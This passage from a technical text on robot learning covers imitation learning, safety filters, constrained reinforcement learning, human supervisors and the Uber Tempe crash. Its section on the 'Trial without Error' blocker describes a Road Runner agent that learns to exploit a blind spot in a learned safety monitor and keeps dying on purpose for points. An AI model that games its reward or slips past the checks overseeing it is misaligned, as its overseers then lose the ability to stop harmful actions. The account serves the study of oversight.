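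In the park, 31.7% of failures involved branches, leaves and similar obstacles that were hard to make out, sometimes even for the pilot. Another 29.3% came from the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, turned back and hit the first one sideways, because it had no memory of anything outside the picture. More rounds of labelling could not fix that, but they did help with trees in plain view, which the drone sometimes hit after the first round and rarely after the third.

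The averages are rough because, at those rates, the test flights would contain only about 16 failures in the park and 10 in the forest. Each round also added data, so the flights alone can't show how much of the improvement came from labelling the learner's states and how much from having more examples. The racing game is better evidence on that point.

### Why labelling is hard for the pilot

A pilot normally pushes the stick, sees the drone respond and eases off. When the policy is flying, the drone does not respond to the stick, so the pilot tends to keep pushing. Ross and colleagues found that their pilot often indicated turns that were too sharp, and that performance could drop quickly once the policy copied them. They added a line to the video that showed roughly where the pilot's joystick input would have taken the drone.

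A second problem was that the correct command arrived late, because the pilot had to react to what the drone did, such as turning suddenly towards a tree. The researchers let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its real speed. Faster flights would need even slower playback, so labelling can take several times as long as flying.

DAgger allows the robot to execute the expert's actions at some steps and the policy's at others. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. In many later systems, the expert takes over control instead of labelling.

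### Newer theory, and two cheaper remedies

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the T² growth can be avoided. If engineers train with the log loss, use one policy for all time steps, and copy a consistent expert whose behaviour that policy can represent, the gap between the cloned policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage.

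Such guarantees are less reassuring for robots because they rely on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which a policy can do with "left" or "right" but not with a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point this out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed control problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic policy grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. These are worst cases, and a slow wheeled robot may behave far better.

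Expert mistakes are another reason to query the expert in the states the learner visits. If one action in twenty is random, only about 1 in 170 demonstrations of 100 steps is free of errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the data needed to match the expert's error-free behaviour from such recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The growth is only polynomial when the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it visits. The experiments used arithmetic and language models, so it is still unclear how much this matters for a wheelchair driver who makes mistakes.

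Two remedies require no labelling. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the next prediction. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting where worst-case error grows like 2^T for single actions and like (k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks of k. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300. Policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an older state, do about as well, so the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions. However, both kinds of policy react late. At ten commands a second, a robot that commits to ten actions can take up to a second to respond to a child who steps out in front of it.

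The other remedy is for the software to add small random changes to the executed commands while the operator drives, so that the recording includes the operator's recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends this for unstable systems, where chunking is generally not enough. It takes no extra operator time, but adding noise near people or walls is hazardous.

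### Recovering the reward behind the driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations score well. The robot then plans or trains to maximise that reward. Engineers usually describe a trajectory ξ by features φ(ξ), such as its length and how much of it runs close to people, and the algorithm looks for the weights w on those features.

As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, including the demonstrations, and doubling all the weights leaves the best route unchanged. The most common remedy comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations, it selects the most random one,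 which has this form:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the numerator over every possible trajectory. This is the choice formula from the previous section with β = 1. Engineers find w by maximising the probability of the demonstrations, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the direction of each update:

change in w ∝ (average features of the demonstrations) − (average features the model expects)

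Suppose an operator drives a delivery robot across a square ten times. The direct route is 40 m long, with 20 m close to people. The detour is 50 m long and stays clear of them. The operator takes the detour eight times. In units of ten metres, the demonstrations average 4.8 for length and 0.4 for closeness. With both weights at zero, the model gives the two routes equal probability, so its expected values are 4.5 and 1.0. The first update therefore raises the weight on length and lowers the weight on closeness. The weights settle at about +0.28 and −0.55, where the model gives the detour a probability of 80%, matching the operator's choices.

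The weight on closeness is sensible, but the weight on length is positive, which rewards longer routes, so the robot would take the long way round even on an empty square. Weights of −1 and −1.19 would send it straight across, and they fit the ten drives equally well because the longer route was always the emptier one. Adding a few drives across an empty square would resolve the ambiguity, as would requiring the weight on length to be zero or negative.

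A correct reward can transfer to places where copied actions are useless. A cloned policy may have learned to turn left at the fountain, whereas a robot that has learned how much to penalize length and crowding can compare routes on any map that shows them. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers to train a model of how drivers valued features such as road type and speed limit. The model could therefore predict routes on streets where a driver had never been. More recently, in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned a map of rewards from a few demonstrations. In simulation, their robot learned to give way to a person in a narrow crossing.

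Transfer fails if the features leave out something the operator cared about. The method also needs a model to predict where actions lead, and it has to recalculate the expected features after every update, which is slow when there are many possible trajectories. Without such a model or further practice, it has no general protection against compounding errors, because Simchowitz and colleagues' result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the recordings.

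### Drawing trajectories in virtual reality

Someone who can't drive a robot well may still be able to draw the path it should take. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), the user wears a headset, sees a simulated robot and its goal, and draws a path on the floor with a handheld controller, using a trigger to set the speed along the way. The software smooths the path and calculates the commands to follow it. The robot immediately drives the path so that the user can keep the demonstration or redo it.

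A few demonstrated paths cannot cover a whole room, so the researchers combined the squared cloning loss with reinforcement learning. The hand-written reward deducts 5 for a collision and 2.5 for running out of time. It adds 5 for reaching the goal, but only in the replayed demonstrations. If the robot also earned this goal reward during its own practice, it would tend to learn the fastest route and barely avoid the user. Without it, the robot learns to steer towards states like those in the demonstrations.

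Twenty-four people without robotics expertise each spent about 20 minutes drawing paths around themselves in a corridor and a room. They rated the drawing method 4.5 out of 5 for intuitiveness. They later watched their personalised policy and two conventional planners in virtual reality, and rated the policy significantly better for comfort, distance and match with their preferences. On a real robot, the personalised policy scored 4.5 for comfort and 4.3 for reflecting their preferences.

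The comparison favours the personalised policy because participants always saw it last and judged it from the same positions they had used for the demonstrations. The conventional planners had no information about individual preferences, so the study shows that personalisation is useful, but not that drawing demonstrations is the best way to achieve it. The user stood still throughout. *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022) followed up with a moving user, but the researchers themselves recorded the demonstrations.

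*Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (De Heuvel, 2026), a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, adds a measure of how well a policy reflects its demonstrations. The measure builds on the *Fréchet distance*, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back. With this measure, engineers can check a policy's style without asking the user to rate every version.

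### Bad demonstrations and written rules

Good demonstrations rarely show what to avoid, so an operator can also record bad ones on purpose. In *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) label each recorded sample +1 for good or −1 for bad, and learn a reward that rises near good samples and falls near bad ones. They add two hand-written terms, one for progress towards the goal and one for distance from obstacles. The learned term has the most weight early in a trip and the goal term has the most near the end, while the obstacle term's weight stays constant.

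Ten times a second, a "teacher" program simulates 120 combinations of speed and turning rate three seconds ahead and picks the one with the highest total score. The simulation requires knowledge of the future that a real robot lacks, so the researchers used DAgger to train a policy that uses only laser readings and the goal's direction. Because the teacher is a program, it can label every state without a human pilot's delays.

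The robot had to board a lift while two simulated people got in and one got out. For each of two layouts, someone steered the robot by keyboard to record roughly 700 good samples and under 200 bad ones. The teacher succeeded in 99.4% and 99.6% of trials, and the trained policy in 98% and 100%. Two existing methods succeeded in between 65% and 79%. Without the learned reward, the teacher's success rate fell to 83% and 80%, so the demonstrations improved on what the hand-written reward terms achieved alone.

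It is less clear how much the bad demonstrations contributed. In a simple scene with one stationary person, adding them lowered the reward near that person and changed the robot's path. In the lift tests, Kim and colleagues removed the entire learned reward but never tested removing only its negative samples. They also ran the policy on a real robot with people boarding a lift, but reported no success rates for those runs.

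The written terms do not guarantee safety either. The obstacle term averages the robot's clearance over three seconds, so open space before and after a moment of near-contact can outweigh it, as can a high score on the other terms.

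## Technical limits on the robot before it moves by itself

A policy copied from demonstrations will sooner or later reach a situation that no demonstration covered, and a policy trained by trial and error has to make errors to learn from. Engineers therefore limit the damage a robot can do before they let either kind of policy control it. They usually add the limits in this order:

1. Train the policy in simulation until it drives tolerably, since simulated crashes cost nothing.
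2. Cap speed, acceleration and motor force in the low-level controller, where the policy cannot change them.
3. Fence off the test area, or hang a net around the flight space.
4. Fit an emergency stop that works without the computer running the policy, because that computer may be what has failed.
5. Define a fallback, such as braking, hovering or landing, that starts automatically when the robot loses its radio link or a sensor.
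6. Add a safety filter, which checks every command and replaces any that would break a safety condition.

### Caps, stops and fallbacks

Speed caps are effective because stopping distance grows faster than speed:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

A delivery robot that starts braking after a 0.3-second delay and decelerates at 2 m/s² needs 0.55 m to stop from 1 m/s and 1.6 m to stop from 2 m/s.

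Caps also limit what the robot can learn. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, capped a drone's commanded rotation at 6 radians per second while it learned to fly faster. They calculated that the fastest possible lap of their figure-of-eight course takes 2.24 seconds under the caps and 2.02 seconds if only the rotors limit the drone. After training, the drone flew the lap in 2.60 seconds.

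An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors. A wheeled robot with automatic brakes then stops, but a drone falls, so the flight space needs a soft floor as well as a net. A person also needs time to react and press the stop, so the fallback and the filter have to work without anyone's help.

To detect a lost link, the robot can check for a short signal that the control station sends several times a second. If the robot starts its fallback behaviour after half a second without the signal, at 1 m/s it will have travelled another half metre. The right fallback depends on what failed and where the robot is. A drone that has lost its link can hover if it still has a position estimate, but without one it would drift and should land. A delivery robot on the pavement should brake, but if it loses its link halfway across a road and its sensors still work, it should finish crossing.

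### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters for robots use a *control barrier function*. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

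dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineer sets. The condition lets h shrink no faster than α times its current value, and at the edge of the safe set h may not shrink at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that a robot that starts in the safe set then stays there, provided some available command always meets the condition.

Suppose a delivery robot is 1.5 m from a wall and has to stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h is the distance minus the margin, or 1.0 m. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1.0 m/s, and the filter reduces a command of 1.4 m/s to 1.0 m/s. At 1.0 m from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and it keeps falling as the robot gets closer, so the robot never crosses the margin.

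The value of α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. A robot approaching a wall at 1.4 m/s starts to slow down 1.9 m away if α is 1, and needs to brake at up to 1.4 m/s². If α is 2, it starts to slow down only 1.2 m away and needs to brake at up to 2.8 m/s², which may be more than its brakes can deliver.

The filter accounts for the speed of a moving obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 0.4 m/s, h shrinks by 0.4 m every second even when the robot stands still, so at h = 1.0 the robot's own limit falls to 0.6 m/s.

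When the robot can move in several directions, the filter picks the allowed command closest to the original. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution for one obstacle. If a is the gradient of h, b = −αh and the commanded velocity v breaks the condition a · v ≥ b, then:

safe velocity = v + a × (b − a · v) / ‖a‖²

This changes only the part of the velocity that points towards the obstacle. For example, a command of 1.4 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s to the left becomes 1.0 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s to the left.

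These calculations assume that the robot can change speed instantly. If the computer commands acceleration instead, the filter also has to restrict how quickly dh/dt changes, as *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) explains. Filtering a drone's commands is harder still because the drone must tilt before it can move sideways. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter that accounts for this in three real flights, which took place in a netted space and involved no learning. The commanded path was a straight line of about 5.5 m through obstacles. Each time, the filter pushed the drone sideways around the obstacles, and the drone reached the goal area without a collision.

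### Shields and predictive filters

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "do not enter the crossing until the light has turned green". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds a filter, called a *shield*, from logical rules like this. The engineer supplies a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, and a program works out which actions could lead to a broken rule.

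*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state before training starts, then blocks the actions whose risk is too high. In one test, an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. With a shield, it slipped in only a few times and earned high rewards early on, whereas an agent without one kept slipping in throughout training, though it eventually earned reasonable rewards.

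The simplified model is the main difficulty. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with 16 headings and 10 speeds, has 1.6 million possible states. Adding one pedestrian who could be on any square raises that to 16 billion.

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a *predictive filter* allows a command if it can find a backup plan that leads from the resulting state to a known safe state, such as standing still. If it finds none, the robot carries out the rest of the last plan it found.

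In the example with the wall, a robot that is moving at 1.4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.49 m to stop and has 1.0 m before the margin. A predictive filter would therefore let it continue at 1.4 m/s, while the barrier function with α = 1 would slow it to 1.0 m/s. The predictive filter gives the policy more freedom, but it makes the robot brake later and harder and takes more computation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a filter that planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead and repeated the calculation 50 times a second.

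### Why a budget for average harm is not enough

*Constrained reinforcement learning* puts the safety limit into training itself. The engineer defines a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a budget d:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ × (cost − d) from the return, where d is the amount of harm the engineer will accept. The program raises the weight λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. The engineer therefore sets d instead of guessing the size of a penalty. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) replaces hand-weighted safety penalties with an explicit constraint in this way to train drones to avoid obstacles.

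The budget applies to the average over many trips, so a single trip can far exceed it. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip, a fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day can have 20 collisions a day and still comply. If the budget is one second per trip inside someone's personal space, a robot can follow a person closely for 100 seconds on one trip and still comply if its other 99 trips are perfect. The drone study gives extra weight to the worst moments within each trajectory, which helps, but a policy can still fail on a rare trip.

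Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that constrained reinforcement learning methods may have to break the limits during training to learn them. They tried one well-known version, constrained policy optimisation, and it did not converge on their drone tasks. These methods are therefore better suited to the simulation stage, and a real robot still needs a check on each command.

### Which action to record

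Suppose the policy commands 1.4 m/s, the filter reduces this to 1.0, and the robot makes good progress. The training data could pair that outcome with either number, and the right choice depends on what the engineers are training:

| Training | Action to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning, which uses only the current policy's own data | 1.4 (commanded) | The algorithm adjusts the probability of actions the policy chose, and it did not choose 1.0 |
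| Off-policy reinforcement learning, which can also use other controllers' data | Either | Recording 1.0 treats the filter as an expert to learn from |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.0 (executed) | The policy should learn to slow down by itself |
| A model of how the robot moves | 1.0 (executed) | Only the executed command moved the robot |

The first two rows follow Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. It is safest to log both actions and when the filter intervened.

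Recording the commanded action can leave the learner with no reason to prefer a less dangerous command. If the filter turns both 1.4 and 3.0 into 1.0, for example, both commands earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is the squared correction, it is 0.16 points for 1.4 and 4 points for 3.0, so the policy learns to command smaller values.

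Without such a penalty, a policy can come to depend on the filter. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles and tested them in more than 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with only a filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter running, but 38.7% without it. A policy trained and tested without a filter succeeded 51.4% of the time. A policy trained with both a filter and a penalty succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter and 92.7% without it. They also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both, and it then walked around real obstacles and climbed real stairs with no filter running.

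Removing the filter is still risky. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, some policies trained with a heavy correction penalty flew about as well without the filter, but every policy broke the safety limits.

### What happens to learning

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following the path exactly would break the limits. Without a filter, the drone broke a limit in 67% to 83% of training steps, depending on the penalty. This fell to about 0.2% when they filtered its actions, penalised corrections and started every run from a safe state.

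With a moderate correction penalty, the drone also reached 80% of its final performance in a tenth of the training steps it needed without a filter or penalty. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but the difference nearly disappeared in a more detailed simulator. By contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) found that training with a filter typically takes longer. On a real robot, the number of steps probably matters more than the computing time because each trial uses battery charge and staff time.

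A filter can make the task harder if the policy has not learned to work with it. In *SAGE* (2026), simulated robots carried a load together. Adding a filter cut the steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. Better training methods raised the success rate to 71.0% with the same filter in place.

Experiments that protect a real robot while it learns are harder to find. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a four-legged robot continue learning on hardware after practice in a simulator. They defined safe ranges for its speed and body height, and a smaller zone inside those ranges. The learning policy controlled the robot within the smaller zone. When the robot reached the edge of that zone, a controller based on a physical model took over and steered it back. The gap between the smaller zone and the safe limits allowed for computing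 and motor delays. The policy learned from its own actions and from the backup controller's.

Mao and colleagues switched the backup off in the first and twentieth 15-second runs to test what the policy had learned. By the twentieth, after 300 seconds of practice, the policy could keep the robot safe without it. With the backup on, the robot also withstood kicks, a sideways push and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. A comparison policy trained only in the simulator could not keep the real robot safe. In these tests, the robot had to walk without falling or losing control, but it had no obstacles to avoid.

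Ren and colleagues first trained a cautious policy on a simple model, then repeatedly updated both the model and the policy with data from a real drone as it flew. The program also allowed less time for the route while the drone followed it accurately, and more time when the error grew too large. In about 100 seconds of flying, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. This method discourages large errors but does not block individual commands, and it cannot yet account for obstacles.

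Neither study counts the violations that its protection prevented on the real robot. The reductions measured in simulation may not carry over, since a filter in simulation often has a nearly perfect model of the robot.

### Filtering the person's commands too

A person who takes over may steer the robot into an obstacle, especially if the robot's mistake has startled them. The filter should come after the switch between policy and person, so that it checks commands from both. The emergency stop should bypass the filter.

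*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on people's commands with 83 volunteers in a car racing simulator. One group had no help. Another had a "last-resort" filter, which took full control when the car was about to leave the safe set. A third had a filter based on a learned barrier function, which changed the driver's input as little as possible.

Compared with no help, the barrier filter significantly reduced how often drivers left the track, but not how often they hit other cars. It intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30% of the time against 20%) but made smaller changes, averaging 0.18 against 0.31 on controls that run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the barrier filter also felt more in control. Arrows on the screen showed them when the system was changing their steering or braking, a feature worth copying on a wheelchair or a delivery robot's remote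 console.

A filter may add little safety when a skilled driver steers the robot at low speed. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steered a real legged robot with and without help. The help reduced their effort, but the improvement in safety was not statistically significant.

### What the guarantee depends on

A filter calculates h from what the robot senses. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, h stays large and the filter passes the command that breaks the glass. Smaller errors also matter. In the wall example, a distance reading that is 0.3 m too long and a delay of 0.2 seconds at 1.0 m/s together use up the entire 0.5 m margin. The drone experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues relied on motion-capture systems, which no delivery robot will have on a pavement.

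The filter's model of the robot also has to be accurate. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor deviations can make a predictive filter fail, and proposes a recovery method. According to *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), a payload or wind can invalidate the guarantee. The paper's filter updates its model during flight, and it kept a 38-gram drone at a safe distance from an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind.

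Engineers can also weaken the guarantee to keep the robot flying. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors of up to 0.127 on their real drone but designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, because the largest values were outliers. They also allowed small violations so that the filter could always find an answer.

Finally, the motors and brakes must be able to carry out the safe command. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* notes that conditions a robot could meet with unlimited power may become impossible to meet when its acceleration or thrust is limited. When that happens, the filter has no safe command to send.

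A filter can also run without enforcing its limit. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter protected simulated drones well but never enforced a speed limit on two simulated legged robots. Its model of those robots was so inaccurate that the allowance for error made the safety condition meaningless, and h stayed far below zero throughout training. Engineers can catch this by recording the lowest value of h in every run and by sending the robot unsafe commands, at low speed and inside the fence, to check that the filter changes them.

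## The human supervisor and the rules for testing

A safety filter enforces only the conditions that engineers wrote into it, so a person also watches the robot during tests and stops it when something else goes wrong. Engineers should treat this supervisor as a safety component with limits, like the brakes. They can measure how fast the person reacts and how long the person stays attentive, then choose a robot speed that suits those limits.

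### Stopping distance with a person in control

The robot keeps moving while the supervisor notices a danger and reaches for the controls, and it then needs more distance to brake. This table applies the stopping-distance formula from the previous section to three illustrative machines:

| | Pavement robot | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 5 m/s | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
| Braking | 1.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
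| Distance during a 1-second reaction | 1.5 m | 5 m | 13.9 m |
| Distance while braking | 0.8 m | 3.1 m | 16.1 m |
| Total | 2.3 m | 8.1 m | 30 m |
| Total with 0.5 s of teleoperation delay as well | 3.0 m | 10.6 m | 36.9 m |
| Total with a 3-second reaction and no delay | 5.3 m | 18.1 m | 57.7 m |

Teleoperation adds delay twice, because the video reaches the operator late and the command takes time to travel back. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, a drone flying at 5 m/s is 1.5 m ahead of where the operator sees it.

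A supervisor also can't react to every obstacle as soon as it appears, because the policy is supposed to deal with it. Suppose a car normally brakes for a crossing at a gentle 3 m/s². From 50 km/h, it has to start braking 32 m away. The supervisor needs 30 m to stop it, so if the car hasn't started braking by then, the supervisor has 2 m, or about 0.15 seconds, to decide that the policy has failed. Taking over sooner is safer, but sometimes interrupts a policy that was about to brake.

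Engineers can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If people may step into the road 20 m ahead, the car can go no faster than 38 km/h with a supervisor who reacts in one second, or 27 km/h with one who reacts in two.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

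| Time before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
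| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Steers left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software discarded the woman's previous positions every time it reclassified her, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

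The operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and someone who reacted in one second and braked at 6 m/s² would have stopped in about 53 m. In the dashcam video, the woman becomes visible only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests.

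Reaction time matters even when an operator responds to an alert. Earlier on the trip, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. With that reaction time, she would have needed about 93 m to stop.

Uber's set-up depended heavily on the human supervisor. Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own systems running, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

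Uber's software also avoided hard braking. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², it waited one second before acting, because its developers worried about false alarms. It didn't alert the operator during that second. If it still couldn't prevent the collision within that limit, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

Uber had made the operator's job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019). It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. This operator had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance, which Uber judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

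The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. It made these main recommendations:

- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system.
- Arizona should require an application for every test programme, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.
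- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety nationally, should make developers submit safety self-assessments and should evaluate them.

By the time the report came out, Uber had gone back to two operators and had started monitoring their attention in real time. It had also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving and allowed its own software to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it.

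### Attention when failures are rare

We can't tell from one crash how often supervisors lose attention, but the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. The problem gets worse as training improves the robot. If a delivery robot needs a takeover every ten minutes, its supervisor acts 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Once the robot needs a takeover only every 40 hours, the supervisor acts about once a working week and watches the rest of the time.

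A camera that tracks the supervisor's eyes detects only some lapses. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on drivers who may have to resume control, Feng (2026) distinguishes where drivers look from whether they understand what is happening, whether they intend to step in and whether they can steer and brake. These abilities develop at different speeds, so a driver who has just looked up may see an obstacle without yet knowing which way to steer. Feng also warns that the first touch of the controls does not fully measure readiness. The Tempe operator, for example, steered before the impact but braked only after it.

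A team can measure how long its supervisors take to bring the robot under control by staging failures on a closed course, for instance by making the robot ignore a foam obstacle when the supervisor doesn't expect it. The slow trials matter more than the average. If a supervisor usually takes one second but took 2.5 seconds in one trial out of 20, the speed limit should allow for 2.5 seconds. The team should run trials both early and late in a shift. Even so, supervisors who know that failures may be staged will probably watch more closely than on an ordinary day.

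### Training a blocker to replace the person

Since nobody can watch a robot forever, a program could learn to recognise the actions that the supervisor stops. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari video games. They chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player's bird. Their method works as follows:

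1. A person watches a slowed-down game while an agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. The person blocks each catastrophic action, a safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The program records every state and action, and whether the person blocked it.
3. A neural network, the *blocker*, learns to predict the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it blocks too much instead of too little.
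4. The blocker replaces the person, the game runs at full speed, and the blocker stays on permanently.

Two of the researchers supervised the agents for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents then learned to play well without causing a catastrophe. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophic action that other agents attempted, including those of an agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden area.

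Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker did not detect the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels and trained it again, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was 50 times lower than without oversight, but still not zero. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns points, including behaviour the blocker misses, so the agent exploited this gap without intending to fool the blocker.

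In a comparison without a blocker, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, despite large penalties. The Pong agent seems to have gradually forgotten what it had learned from the penalties. When the researchers stopped its learning after it had mastered the game, its attempts to cause catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game. A robot that keeps learning therefore needs its blocker even after months of good behaviour.

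The amount of human time depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic:

human time = time to judge one observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it produced about 100,000 observations per catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from this agent would take 110 days of continuous watching, with only one catastrophe to block every 22 hours. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the examples would take at least a year.

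Practising in simulation makes a robot's real accidents rarer, but it leaves the blocker with few examples to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes on purpose, and a simulator is a sensible place to do so if its accidents look enough like real ones.

The games were also easier to supervise than a street. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and they could slow the game down. On a street, a team can slow its robot but not an approaching cyclist. *Trial without Error* shows that a blocker trained on a few hours of human judgment can take over the supervision when the danger is simple, but it doesn't justify relying on a blocker alone around people.

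*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a program alongside the robot's policy to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person remains as a backstop but will have even less to do than an ordinary supervisor, so the vigilance problem remains.

### Explaining the car to its supervisor

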